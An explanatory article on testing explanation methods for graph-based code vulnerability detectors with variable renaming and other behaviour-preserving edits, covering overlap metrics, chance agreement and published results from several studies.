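# Testing explanations of code models with variable renaming and other behaviour-preserving edits

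## Code models, their explanations and edits that keep behaviour

A code model is a neural network that takes source code as input and classifies, describes or generates code. Many code models are vulnerability detectors, which label a function "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable" without giving reasons. An explanation method, or explainer (some papers say "interpreter"), is a separate procedure that scores parts of the input by how much they contributed to the model's output, so that a programmer can see which statements influenced the label. One way to test an explainer is to change a program's text but not its behaviour, run the model and the explainer again, and check whether the explanation still highlights the same statements.

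Take this C function, which copies bytes into a buffer:

```c
void store(char *buf, const char *src, int n) {
    int len = 0;
    if (n > 0) {
        len = n + 1;
    }
    memcpy(buf, src, len);
}
```

The call to `memcpy` copies `len` bytes from `src` into `buf`. If the caller has set aside only `n` bytes for `buf`, the copy runs one byte past the end, a small buffer overflow. The mistake is in `len = n + 1` and the harm comes at the copy. Here is the function again with every variable renamed:

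```c
void store(char *a, const char *b, int c) {
    int d = 0;
    if (c > 0) {
        d = c + 1;
    }
    memcpy(a, b, d);
}
```

Both versions compile to the same machine code, apart from debugging information. Suppose a detector marks both as vulnerable, and an explainer picks out `len = n + 1` in the first. A programmer would expect it to pick out `d = c + 1` in the second, since the bug has not moved. But the model's input has changed in ten places, and if the model learned in training to associate the name `len` with overflows, its two verdicts may depend on different features of the code.

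Explanations sometimes change when variables are renamed. *Robin* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a C program that compares two strings and a copy with new variable names. The paper's classifier, which sorts programs by what they do, put both in the same class. The explainer marked the five most important features of each version, but only one feature was in both sets. This example was chosen to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often such changes happen.

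### From source text to verdict

A network computes with numbers, so the function must first be turned into vectors. Code models differ a good deal in how they do this.

The simplest input is a sequence of tokens, the words and symbols of the code in order, such as `if`, `(`, `n`, `>`, `0`. Language models take this kind of input, both those pretrained on code, such as CodeBERT, and general ones, such as GPT-4. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these two groups from networks trained directly on code for one programming task, whose input often includes information about the code's structure.

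A syntax tree is one such account, and it records how the tokens nest. In the example, the `if` statement is a node with two branches, one for the condition and one for the body, and the names and constants are at the leaves. TBCNN, the classifier in the string-comparison case, runs a convolution over such a tree.

A code graph represents a program as nodes joined by edges. The kind that matters most for explanations of vulnerabilities is the program dependence graph (PDG), whose edges show which statements control others or supply their data. Apart from the function's entry, where the parameters come in, the example has four nodes: the initialisation `len = 0`, the test `n > 0`, the assignment `len = n + 1`, and the copy. An edge runs from the test to the assignment because the test controls whether the assignment runs. The assignment and the initialisation each have an edge to the copy,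 which uses the value of `len` from the assignment when `n` is positive and from the initialisation otherwise. No edge joins the test to the copy, because the copy runs either way and the test affects it only through the assignment. The graph's structure does not depend on the variables' names.

Vulnerability detectors take different graphs as input. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreters for GNN-Based Vulnerability Detection*, studied four detectors. IVDetect takes the program dependence graph (PDG), as does DeepWukong in their set-up. Reveal takes a code property graph, which adds the syntax tree and control flow to the dependences. Devign joins the syntax tree, control flow, data flow and the order of the code as written into one graph.

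The contents of the graph's nodes still depend on names. *Vulnerability Detection with Fine-Grained Interpretations* (Li, Wang and Nguyen, 2021) introduced IVDetect, which builds the vector for a statement from several ingredients. One is the sequence of variable, method and class names in the statement, split into sub-tokens. IVDetect discards single-character sub-tokens as noise, so `len = n + 1` contributes only `len`, and after the renaming above it contributes nothing to this ingredient. The copy statement goes from four sub-tokens to one, `memcpy`. The renaming therefore changes a fair part of what the nodes contain, even though the graph keeps exactly the same shape.

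The four detectors are all graph neural networks (GNNs). Every node starts with its own vector, and in each round of message passing the network recomputes that vector from its old value and the vectors of the node's neighbours. After one round, the copy's vector therefore contains information from the assignment, and after two rounds it also contains information from the test. Pooling then merges the node vectors into one, by addition in Reveal, and a final classifier turns the result into a score for "vulnerable". A new name in one node thus also changes the vectors of the nodes around it, and through them the pooled vector. This makes explanation hard, because the explainer has to divide a single score among statements whose vectors already contain information from one another.

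### How explainers arrive at their scores

The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) groups GNN explainers that deal with one prediction at a time into four families, according to where their scores come from.

Gradient-based explainers measure how strongly the output responds to small changes. GradCAM takes the gradient of the verdict's score with respect to the last layer's node vectors and averages it into one weight for each vector component. It then scores each node by the weighted sum of its vector's components.

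Decomposition-based explainers pass the output score back layer by layer to the input, using rules meant to keep the total constant. DeepLIFT does this relative to a neutral reference input. It attributes the difference between the two outputs to the differences between the two inputs, which still works where the gradient is zero. GNN-LRP scores walks through the graph, with one step for each layer of the network. In a two-layer network, one such walk in the example goes from the test to the assignment to the copy.

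The mask- and search-based family (perturbation-based, in the survey's terms) removes or fades parts of the graph and records what happens to the prediction. GNNExplainer puts a number between 0 and 1 on each edge and node feature, starting from random values, and adjusts these numbers so that the faded graph still yields the original prediction. Formally it seeks the subgraph S with the highest mutual information with the prediction Y,

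H(Y) − H(Y | S),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Y) is constant once training is over, so the whole task is to make H(Y | S) small: given only S, as little doubt as possible should remain about the verdict. A cap on the number of edges stops S from growing into the full graph. IVDetect produces its lists of suspect statements with this explainer. PGExplainer trains a small network that takes the vectors at the two ends of an edge and returns the probability that the edge belongs in the explanation. SubgraphX prunes nodes by Monte Carlo tree search and rates what is left by its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory for how much a member adds, on average, to the groups it could join. It returns a connected piece of the graph, whereas the edges that the other two select may lie scattered.

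Surrogate explainers fit a simpler model around one input and take the explanation from that model. LIME makes small changes to the example, collects the code model's predictions on the changed versions, and fits a linear regression whose weights serve as scores. LEMNA uses a nonlinear approximation instead and is designed for networks that process sequences. *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025), a benchmark of GNN explainers on chemical data, notes a weakness of this approach in two graph methods. Their explanations are faithful to the surrogate, and may be poor where the surrogate imitates the network badly.

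Papers differ in how they group explanation methods into families. *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (2024) classes SubgraphX as a "generation-based" method, while Yuan and colleagues group it with GNNExplainer. A statement about how a whole family behaves is therefore worth checking against the list of methods it is based on.

For edited programs, it probably matters more whether the explainer starts afresh on each one. GNNExplainer fits a new mask for every program, SubgraphX runs a new search, and LIME and LEMNA fit a new surrogate. PGExplainer trains its edge predictor once, on many programs, and then applies it unchanged. GradCAM, DeepLIFT and GNN-LRP fit nothing and calculate their explanations from the detector's own weights. Hu and colleagues call all the mask- and search-based explainers "instance-dependent". That label doesn't fit PGExplainer well, though they do mention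 its training on the whole dataset when they explain its results.

In the Robin paper, Li and colleagues argue that fitting afresh for each example makes overfitting to that example's peculiarities likely, so a slight edit can change the explanation a lot. This is plausible, but GNNExplainer's explanations may also change because it starts from random values, so two runs can differ even on the same unedited program. Fitting afresh is also slow. On TBCNN, LIME took about 111 seconds to explain one program, while Robin, which is trained once in advance, took 0.4 seconds.

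### Edits sorted by what they touch

A behaviour-preserving edit, called a "semantic-preserving transformation" in the papers, changes source code without changing what the program does. These edits affect different parts of a model's input, and it helps to sort them by how deeply they change it.

*On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models* (Rabin, Bui and colleagues, 2020) lists how six edits affect the syntax tree, and notes that variable renaming changes the values at the leaves but not the tree's structure. Renaming also leaves the shape of the dependence graph unchanged.

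Other edits change the syntax and keep the dependences. In the example one could write the test backwards:

```c
    if (!(n <= 0)) {
        len = n + 1;
    }
```

The syntax tree gains a negation and a different comparison. The PDG keeps its four nodes and three edges, but the text in one node changes. Swapping two independent statements is a similar edit, which Rabin and colleagues describe as two subtrees changing places in the syntax tree. For hardware descriptions, *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) lists identifier names, redundant grouping and the order of interchangeable operands as things that can vary without changing the circuit's intended behaviour.

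Edits of the last class change the dependence graph itself. The easiest to make is a junk line:

```c
    int len = 0;
    int spare = 7;
```

Nothing uses `spare`, so the program behaves as before, but the graph has a fifth node, with no data edge to the other four. A junk line can also go between existing nodes. If `len = len + 0;` is added just before the copy, the copy gets its value from the new line, which gets it from the assignment or the initialisation. The test is now three steps from the copy instead of two. That is a real change of input for a GNN, because each round of message passing covers one step.

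The classes are not sharply separated. Turning a `switch` into a chain of `if` and `else if` changes the syntax, but it also replaces one branching node with several. The sorting above is based on the PDG. The graphs in Devign and Reveal include the syntax tree, so even the backwards test adds nodes to them. Readers therefore need to know which graph a study means when it reports that an edit "does not change the graph".

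"Behaviour-preserving" needs similar care. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026), which applied edits of this kind to 226 code changes, claims preservation only under the notion of equivalence that the study adopts. The fifteen edits that Hu and colleagues draw on include deleting code "without semantics", with `printf()` as the example, although a program that no longer prints does behave differently for whoever reads its output. Their standard is that the label stays the same: a vulnerable function remains vulnerable. For a test of explanations that may well be enough, provided the deleted line has no part in the bug. (A careless `printf` can be a vulnerability in its own right.)

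### Metamorphic testing

The method of editing an input and comparing the two outputs comes from software testing. Testers normally need an oracle, a way to know the correct output, but often they don't have one. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed checking a relation between several outputs instead. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in an undirected graph. The answer is hard to check in a large graph, but the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x. If the program gives two different distances, it has a bug, and testers can tell this without knowing the true distance. Equal distances don't show that the program is correct, because both could be wrong.

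For code models, the metamorphic relation is that equivalent programs should get the same output. Rabin and colleagues tested three models that guess a Java method's name from its body. One of them, code2vec, correctly predicted `compareTo` for a method with a variable called `other`, but predicted `getCount` after the variable was renamed `var0`. The changed prediction reveals an error without anyone having to judge which method names are good. This has become a standard test of predictions. Asgari and colleagues reviewed 45 studies that apply metamorphic testing to code models, found that all of them test robustness, and named explainability among the qualities left for future work. Li and colleagues and Hu and colleagues had already compared explanations under such edits two years before that review.

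Explanations are even harder than predictions to check against an oracle, a source of known right answers. A security expert can find the right verdict for a detector with enough effort, but nobody knows which statements the network actually relied on, and Li and colleagues point out that this holds even for the training examples. Testers can instead check a relation between two explanations. When the model gives the same verdict on a program and on its edited version, the explainer should identify the same statements in both. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses a different relation, changing one input feature at a time and checking whether the prediction changes as expected from that feature's importance score.

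The relation between two explanations is weaker than the one between two distances. A path must have the same length in both directions, but a network may rely on different statements after a renaming, especially a network like IVDetect, which builds its node vectors partly from names. In the original shortest-path example, Chen and colleagues require only the distance to stay the same when the endpoints are swapped. They note that the path may differ, since a graph can contain several shortest paths. Similarly, more than one set of statements can be sufficient for a model's verdict. An explainer that picks one set before the edit and another after it breaks the relation, even though both explanations may be correct.

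## How the test is run and scored

Testing an explainer requires a trained code model, a set of programs and a tool that edits them. The tester picks programs that the model classifies correctly, edits each one, and drops those whose predicted label changes. The tester then runs the explainer on both versions of every remaining program, works out which statements in the two versions correspond, and measures how far the two explanations overlap. Choices at each step can shift the final score a good deal, so two studies that both report 0.6 may have measured rather different things.

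### Choosing programs and holding the verdict fixed

Hu and colleagues took their functions from Big-Vul, a collection of C and C++ code from 348 open-source projects with 11,834 vulnerable functions. They made four edited copies of each vulnerable function with CloneGen, an open-source tool that offers fifteen kinds of edit. The first copy differs from the original only in its variable names. The other three combine the first five, the first ten and all fifteen kinds of edit, so each copy differs more from the original than the one before.

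The test included a function only if the detector flagged the original and all four edited copies. An explanation accounts for one particular verdict, so if an edit changes the verdict, the explanation should change too. Requiring all four copies also means that the scores for one edit and for fifteen come from the same functions, so a drop between them can't come from a different sample. However, this rule excludes functions whose verdict changes between versions. Explanations of those functions are probably the least stable, in which case the remaining scores somewhat overstate how stable the explanations are.

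Hu and colleagues also leave out false alarms, which they consider unfair to explain. Localisation accuracy measures how well the named statements match the statements known to cause the vulnerability, so it can't be calculated for false alarms, which have no such statements. But comparing two explanations only requires the detector to give the same verdict both times. The four detectors have a precision of 52 to 54 per cent, so nearly half of their alarms are false, and a steady explanation could also help a programmer who has to dismiss one.

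These detectors are so weak that a correct verdict doesn't mean much anyway. Hu and colleagues trained them on vulnerable functions and their non-vulnerable counterparts. If the test data are also about evenly split, a detector that flagged every function as vulnerable would reach an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 67 per cent, whereas the best of the four detectors reached 65 per cent.

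An edit can also change a detector's score without changing its label. For example, a detector might score a function 0.95 for "vulnerable" before an edit and 0.55 after it, giving the same label with much less confidence. A stricter test would require the two scores to be close.

Some explainers give different results from run to run, so testing them requires a further control, which is to explain the unedited program twice. *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Discovery* (Ganz, Härterich and colleagues, 2021) compares twelve explainers on three detectors, and four of the twelve, including GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GNN-LRP, vary in this way. If such an explainer's explanations before and after a renaming overlap by 0.7, and two runs on the unedited program also overlap by 0.7, the renaming has had no visible effect. The score that Hu and colleagues define makes no allowance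 for variation between runs.

### Matching statements across versions

After a renaming every statement is still on its old line, so the tester can compare explanations by line number. This stops working as soon as an edit adds or moves a line. Here is the function `store` from the previous section with a junk line added and the lines numbered:

```c
1  void store(char *buf, const char *src, int n) {
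2      int len = 0;
3      int spare = 7;
4      if (n > 0) {
5          len = n + 1;
6      }
7      memcpy(buf, src, len);
8  }
```

Suppose an explainer picked the test, the assignment and the copy in the original, on lines 3, 4 and 6. In the new version it picks the same three statements, now on lines 4, 5 and 7. A comparison by line number finds only line 4 in common, and even that match is false, because line 4 used to hold the assignment and now holds the test. Two thirds of the explanation therefore seem to be missing, although it hasn't changed.

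Edits that split a statement also make it harder to decide what counts as a match. For example, one of CloneGen's edits swaps `for` and `while` loops, so the single line `for (i = 0; i < n; i++)` becomes an initialisation above the loop, a test in the loop's header and an increment at the end of its body. If the explainer picked the `for` line before the edit and picks only the test afterwards, the tester has to decide whether that is a match. A lenient rule accepts any of the three pieces, while a strict rule requires all three, which take up three places in the top-k explanation instead of one.

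An edit can also delete a statement that the explainer picked in the original. No explanation of the new version can contain that statement, so counting it as a miss penalises the explainer for the editing tool's change. An explainer that picks an inserted statement such as `int spare = 7;` should score lower, because it points the programmer to a line unrelated to the bug. A reasonable rule is therefore to remove deleted statements from the first explanation before comparing, but to leave inserted ones in the second. The editing tool is the best source for matching statements between the two versions, because it could record where it puts each one. Reconstructing the matches afterwards from the text is much less reliable, particularly when all the names have changed too.

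Hu and colleagues define their score as the overlap of two sets of graph nodes, but the definition does not specify when a node in the edited program counts as the same node as before. This hardly matters for the renamed copies. For the copies with all fifteen edits, which include junk code, reordered statements and deletions, part of any drop in the score could come from how nodes are matched.

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, put the general point in mathematical form. Write f for the model, x for the input and ρ[g]x for the input after a transformation g. The model is invariant if f(ρ[g]x) = f(x), so its output stays the same. An explanation e can relate to the transformation in two ways:

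invariance: e(ρ[g]x) = e(x)

equivariance: e(ρ[g]x) = ρ′[g]e(x)

Here ρ′[g] applies the corresponding transformation to the explanation. Their example is a model that detects an abnormal heartbeat in an electrocardiogram. If the whole signal shifts in time, the verdict should not change, but the highlighted stretch should shift with the signal. An explanation that marks statements in code should likewise be equivariant, with the matching of statements serving as ρ′[g]. Comparing raw line numbers is wrong here because it tests for invariance. Invariance suits explainers listing the training examples that most influenced a verdict, since that list should be the same before and after the edit.

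Crabbé and van der Schaar score an explainer by averaging the similarity of e(ρ[g]x) and ρ′[g]e(x) over all transformations g, or over a random sample of them (50 in two of their experiments) when there are too many. The number of possible renamings is also practically unlimited, but Hu and colleagues use only one for each function. Another set of names might give the same function a different score. Averaging over many functions evens out these differences, but it can't show how much the choice of names matters.

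The framework only partly fits code edits. It requires each transformation to be reversible by another in the same set. Renaming variables and swapping independent statements meet this condition, but deleting a statement loses information that no later edit can recover. The framework also assumes that the model is exactly invariant to the transformations. A GNN whose only input is the program dependence graph is exactly invariant to some edits. For example, swapping two independent statements at most changes the order in which the nodes are listed, which doesn't affect a GNN's output. Devign's graph also has edges for the order of the code, so the swap changes the graph itself. Invariance isn't guaranteed for renaming with either graph, because renaming changes what the nodes contain.

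Crabbé and van der Schaar tested how explanations behave when a model is only nearly invariant, using convolutional networks for images and heartbeats. They trained one version on randomly shifted examples, so that its predictions were almost invariant under shifts. The equivariance of the explanations that score input features still broke down significantly. They conclude that an explainer that is robust on an exactly invariant model may not be robust on a nearly invariant one. Code models that keep their label after a renaming are at best nearly invariant, so the explanations before and after may overlap little even when the model's output has barely changed.

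### Dice, Jaccard and a published example

Once the statements match up, the two explanations are simply two sets, A and B. The usual measures of their overlap are

Dice: D = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Jaccard: J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Dice and Jaccard scores both run from 0 for no common elements to 1 for identical sets. Because the union has |A| + |B| − |A ∩ B| elements, J = D/(2 − D). The Jaccard score is therefore lower except at 0 and 1, where the two are equal. For example, a Dice score of 0.6 corresponds to a Jaccard score of 0.43. The conversion works for a single pair of explanations but not for averages. Two pairs with Dice scores of 0 and 1 average 0.5 on both measures, but converting the average Dice score would give 0.33.

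Hu and colleagues use Dice to compare explanations with each other. They use Jaccard, which they call "intersection over union", to compare explanations with the known cause of a vulnerability, so the two kinds of score are on different scales.

Their running example is a 22-line function from a decoder for JBIG2 images. (The caption labels it CVE-2017-9995, but the text has "CVE-1016-9601", which is evidently a misprint.) Line 11 calculates a new page height as a signed integer, and the result can be negative. The test on line 13 then fails, the page doesn't grow, and line 19 writes past the end of the buffer. The patch changes the type of the variable on line 11. Hu and colleagues list the lines that each of six explainers picked for the Devign detector, in the original and after a renaming of the variables. PGExplainer picked lines 1, 4, 5, 10, 11, 14, 15 and 19 in the original and lines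 1, 2, 4, 10, 11, 14, 15 and 19 in the renamed copy. The two sets share seven lines, so the Dice score is 14/16, or 0.875. Hu and colleagues work out only this one, and the other scores follow from the lines they list:

| Explainer | Lines before | Lines after | Shared | Dice | Jaccard | Dice expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | 8 | 8 | 7 | 0.875 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| DeepLIFT | 11 | 10 | 9 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
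| GNN-LRP | 10 | 9 | 8 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| SubgraphX | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| GradCAM | 9 | 9 | 7 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| GNNExplainer | 7 | 7 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

These scores look high, and all twelve explanations include line 11, where the mistake is, but the measure gives that line no extra weight. PGExplainer lost its eighth match because it replaced line 5, a call that reports an error, with line 2, which contains only the function's opening brace. Its score would have been the same if it had replaced line 11 with the brace instead.

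### Chance agreement and the percentage budget

The explanations in the example are also large, covering between a third and a half of the function's 22 lines. Sets of lines that size overlap a good deal even when chosen at random.

If two explanations each pick the same fraction of a graph's nodes at random, their expected Dice score equals that fraction. Let the graph have n nodes and the fraction be q. A given node is in both explanations with probability q², so the expected overlap is q²n nodes. Each explanation has qn nodes, so the expected Dice score is 2q²n / 2qn = q. Two random explanations that each pick a fifth of the nodes will score about 0.2, and two that each pick half will score about 0.5.

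For the JBIG2 function even this is too low. Ten of its 22 lines are blank or hold only a comment or a closing brace, and none of the twelve explanations includes any of them, so the explanations were in effect drawn from the other 12 lines. Two random sets of eight lines out of 12 have an expected Dice score of 8/12, or 0.67, and the last column of the table gives the corresponding figure for each explainer. PGExplainer and SubgraphX score about 0.2 above chance, GNNExplainer 0.13 above, GNN-LRP and GradCAM barely above, and DeepLIFT slightly below. DeepLIFT picked 11 of the 12 lines before the renaming and 10 after it. Two sets of those sizes must share at least nine lines, and these share exactly nine, so DeepLIFT's score, though the second highest in the table, is the lowest possible for explanations of that size.

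High agreement is easier to reach in the example than in the main experiment, because the example's explanations are raw outputs with no size limit. To calculate average agreement after edits, Hu and colleagues take only the top 20 per cent of the nodes, so chance agreement is about 0.2. The best explainer averages a little over 0.6 after a renaming, well above chance.

This holds only if they count the overlap in nodes. They define the budget in nodes but give their example in lines, and one line can contain many nodes when the graph includes the syntax tree, as Devign's does. If an explanation picks a fifth of all nodes at random, it will include at least one node from a ten-node line about 89 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Two random explanations would then agree on most lines with that many nodes. Chance agreement also rises if explainers tend to pick the same kinds of nodes regardless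 of the program, so q is best treated as a minimum.

Edits that change the size of the graph complicate the calculation. Let the original have n nodes and the edited version m, with s nodes in common. Random explanations of qn and qm nodes share q²s nodes on average, so the expected Dice score is

2q²s / (qn + qm) = 2qs / (n + m).

If the edit only adds nodes, s equals n. When such an edit increases the number of nodes by 50% (m = 1.5n), chance agreement falls from q to 0.8q.

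The maximum falls as well. The first explanation has qn nodes and the second qm, which is more, so they can share at most qn. Dice therefore can't exceed

2qn / (qn + qm) = 2n / (n + m),

and for m = 1.5n this is 0.8. An explainer that ranked the original nodes exactly as before, above all the new ones, would still lose a fifth of its score, simply because it has to fill a bigger budget with something. If the edits double the graph, the maximum is 0.67.

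Using a fixed number of nodes removes this cap, but five nodes may be most of a short function and very little of a long one. Ganz and colleagues rank by percentage partly because code graphs vary widely in size. A tester could avoid both problems by taking a percentage of the nodes in the original graph and using that same number of nodes for the edited version.

Ganz and colleagues are among the few who measured chance agreement. They delete edges from the code graph at random, with probabilities from 0.005 to 0.75, and check what share of the top 10 per cent of nodes stays in the top 10 per cent. The score is the area under the curve of this share against deletion probability. Deleting edges leaves the nodes in place, so random explanations should agree on 0.1 of their top nodes at every probability, which gives an area of 0.1 × 0.745, or about 0.07. Their random explainer scored 0.07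 on two detectors and 0.08 on the third. By the same calculation, the highest possible score is 0.745, not 1, so Integrated Gradients, their most robust explainer, was close to the maximum with 0.71 to 0.72.

### Steady explanations with no content

Hu and colleagues' criteria have a precedent in malware research. In *Can We Trust Your Explanations?*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2020) examined five explainers, including LIME and LEMNA, for classifiers that recognise malicious Android apps from 295 features, mostly permissions and calls to system functions. They judged the explainers by "stability", "robustness" and "effectiveness", and measured similarity by the Dice score of the top k features. Hu and colleagues use the same three names and the same formula, but cite neither Fan and colleagues nor Ganz and colleagues.

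The two papers define only "stability" the same way, as the agreement between two similarly trained models' explanations of the same input. Fan and colleagues measure "robustness" without editing the app. They average the similarity between its explanation and those of other apps with the same predicted label, then subtract the average similarity to those of apps with different labels. For "effectiveness", they change the values of the top k features and check whether the prediction changes. Hu and colleagues instead compare the explanation with the vulnerability's patch, which tests whether it matches the bug rather than whether it reflects the model's behaviour.

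The subtraction protects against explainers that give the same output whatever the model does. Fan and colleagues illustrate this problem with an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in an image. Used as an explainer, it would score very well for stability and robustness but reveal nothing about the model. For code, an "explainer" could always pick the function's first line and every call. Renaming variables would never change its output, so it would score a perfect 1 for consistency under edits. Fan and colleagues' robustness score would expose an explainer that picks the same features for every app, because the two averages would cancel out, but Hu and colleagues' score has no such subtraction.

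In Ganz and colleagues' experiments on their version of the Reveal detector, eight of the twelve explainers scored 0.71 for consistency when edges disappeared, close to the maximum. But removing the nodes these explainers ranked highest reduced the detector's accuracy less than removing nodes at random (0.10 against 0.18, again as areas under a curve). Seven of the eight, all but GNN-LRP, also picked the same types of node in vulnerable and non-vulnerable code. Ganz and colleagues observe that explainers of this kind put most of the weight on the graph's root nodes, which every function has and which don't help a security expert. High consistency is therefore of little use unless a second measure confirms that the picked nodes matter to the model.

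Their test doesn't use behaviour-preserving edits. Removing a data-flow edge usually produces a graph that belongs to a different program or to no program at all, and their definition doesn't require the verdict to stay the same. They were concerned with attackers who might disguise a program's control or data flow to mislead the explainer.

These overlap scores also ignore whether a feature counts for or against the verdict. In an example from Fan and colleagues, LIME treats the permission to read text messages as evidence that an app is malicious, while SHAP, another surrogate explainer, treats it as evidence that the app is not. The permission is among the top five features for both, so a Dice score counts it as agreement.

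### Whether the edits really preserve behaviour

The test assumes that both versions of a program do the same thing. The edit that deletes `printf()` calls breaks this assumption, and it can also affect the scoring. In the JBIG2 function, line 14 writes a debugging message that contains the new height. Hu and colleagues count this line among the five that make up the vulnerability, because they collect these lines by following the variable forward from the patch. If the programmer had used `printf()` for the message, the edit would have deleted a line that a good explanation should contain.

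No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike, so testers either use editing rules designed to preserve behaviour or run both versions and compare the results. In *Auto-SPT*, Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues (2025) take the second approach on a large scale, using a language model to write the edits. They built the system to test clone detectors (models that judge whether two pieces of code do the same thing) rather than explanations.

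Auto-SPT works in stages. The language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sees five Python programs and a list of the edits it has already proposed, and has to describe a new edit that would apply to all five. It then writes a program that carries out the edit on any source file, in 20 attempts. The system runs each attempt on a set of sample programs that come with unit tests, and rates it by

R(T) = (1/n) Σ A(xᵢ, T(xᵢ)) · L(xᵢ, T(xᵢ)),

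where A is 1 if the edited program still passes its tests and 0 if not, and L is the distance that a clone detector sees between the two versions. The best attempt thus keeps the tests passing and confuses the detector as much as possible. In the last stage a search combines up to ten edits in a row and tests the program again after each one. The 20 new edits proved far stronger than older ones. With the clone detector based on CodeBERT, the average distance between a program and its edited version rose to 0.947, where 1 means "not a clone", against 0.243 for a set of edits from earlier work.

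Even simple edits can go wrong. An edit counts as successful if it changes the program and the program still passes its tests, so it can fail by breaking the program or by finding nothing to change. An existing hand-written tool renamed variables successfully in 989 of 1,000 programs, while the version written by the language model succeeded in 760. The first result shows that nearly every program had something to rename. If both tools worked on the same sample, the generated one must have failed on at least 229 programs that it could have edited. The new edits range from 11 to 840 successes in 1,000 programs.

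Unit tests suit Auto-SPT's material, which is programming contest solutions. They would be harder to use for vulnerability detectors. A C function like those in Big-Vul usually can't run without the rest of its project. Ordinary tests also don't trigger the vulnerability, so an edit could repair the bug without failing any of them. For example, the patch for the JBIG2 function changes the type on line 11, which makes no difference when the height is a normal positive number. The patched and vulnerable functions would therefore both pass a test suite that contained only well-formed images. To be sure that the bug is still there after an edit, a tester would have to run both versions on an input that triggers it.

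Auto-SPT also looks for the worst case, while Hu and colleagues apply their edits in a fixed order and average the results. Either approach can be useful for testing explanations, but their scores are not comparable. Stronger edits also make it harder to match statements between the original and edited programs. One of the new edits, "State Machine Enumeration with Dynamic Dispatch", judging by its name, turns a program's control flow into a table of states. After such an edit, there may be no single statement that corresponds to `len = n + 1`, so the tester would have nothing to compare the original explanation with.

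## What happened to explanations of graph-based vulnerability detectors

The main evidence on graph-based detectors comes from an experiment Hu and colleagues published in July 2023. When only the variables were renamed, no explainer kept much more than 60 per cent of its original explanation, and one kept less than 25 per cent. The explainer whose explanations changed least was also among the worst at finding the vulnerability, so the renaming results mean little without the study's other measures.

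### Four detectors and fifteen edits

Hu and colleagues ran six explainers (GNN-LRP, DeepLIFT, GradCAM, GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX) on each of four detectors. The table gives the detectors' results in per cent. The last column is estimated from precision and recall, assuming that the test data contain equal numbers of vulnerable and non-vulnerable functions.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Non-vulnerable functions flagged (estimate) |
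|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWukong | 53.3 | 78.2 | 63.4 | 68 |
| Devign | 53.7 | 74.3 | 62.4 | 64 |
| IVDetect | 52.5 | 86.2 | 65.3 | 78 |
| Reveal | 52.4 | 82.1 | 64.0 | 75 |

By this estimate, IVDetect flags 86 per cent of the vulnerable functions and 78 per cent of the others. Its prediction hardly depends on whether a function is vulnerable, so a correct explanation of that prediction may have little to do with the vulnerability.

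The edits come from CloneGen, whose developers built it to mislead clone detectors. The next table lists what each of the four copies adds to the one before:

| Copy | Edits added at this step |
|---|---|
| 1 edit | rename all variables |
| 5 edits | swap `for` and `while` loops; change `while` blocks; change `do-while` blocks; turn `if-else` into `if-else-if` |
| 10 edits | turn `if-else-if` into `if-else`; turn `switch` into a chain of `if-else-if`; change logical expressions; change operators such as `i++`; change increments such as `+=` |
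| 15 edits | change constants; change variable and function definitions; insert junk code; reorder independent statements; delete code "without semantics", such as `printf()` |

The number of edits is a poor guide to how much a function changes, because most edits apply only to functions that contain a particular construct. The function `store` from the first section has no loop, no `else`, no `switch` and no increment. Of the second to tenth edits, only the change to logical expressions could alter it, so its copy with one edit would be almost the same as its copy with ten. The sixth edit is also the opposite of the fifth and may undo it. Hu and colleagues don't report how many functions each edit changed.

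They compared the top 20 per cent of nodes because the explainers located vulnerabilities best at that size.

### Overlap after one, five, ten and fifteen edits

After renaming alone, PGExplainer reached a little over 60 per cent overlap, the best result in the experiment. For a graph of 50 nodes, the explanation contains ten, so about six stayed and four changed, although the program behaved the same. DeepLIFT reached about 60 per cent on IVDetect and about 50 per cent on the other three detectors, and GradCAM and GNN-LRP did about as well. GNNExplainer did worst, with less than 25 per cent on every detector.

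Chance agreement is about 20 per cent, so PGExplainer's best result is about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. GNNExplainer's results are hard to distinguish from those of an explainer that picks nodes at random each time.

Overlap fell only slightly up to ten edits and then sharply at fifteen. Hu and colleagues attribute this to changes in the graph's structure. After fifteen edits, overlap was still above 35 per cent for PGExplainer but below 10 per cent for GNNExplainer.

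That last figure is odd because it is well below 20 per cent. Random explanations would overlap by only 10 per cent if the edits had replaced half of the nodes or added enough nodes to triple the graph's size. Either the edits changed the graphs a great deal, or the comparison missed nodes that did correspond, or GNNExplainer tended to select the inserted code. In the first two cases, the expected overlap fell for every explainer, and part of the drop at fifteen edits does not reflect instability in the explanations.

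Hu and colleagues describe their results differently in the abstract and the results section. In the abstract, they credit the "instance-independent" explainers (GradCAM, DeepLIFT and GNN-LRP) with the more consistent explanations. In the results section, PGExplainer, which they class as instance-dependent, ranks first. Both can be true because the instance-dependent group contains both the best and the worst explainer, while the three instance-independent ones lie close together in between. Users choose a single explainer, so the ranking in the results section is more useful to them.

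Their reason for the decent scores of the other three is also doubtful. They argue that small changes to the input don't change the model's parameters or gradients. The parameters do stay fixed after training, but the gradients of a nonlinear network depend on the input, so a renaming that alters the node vectors will normally alter the gradients too. If these explanations held up fairly well, it was because the gradients changed little, which the experiment didn't measure.

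### Other explainers and retrained detectors

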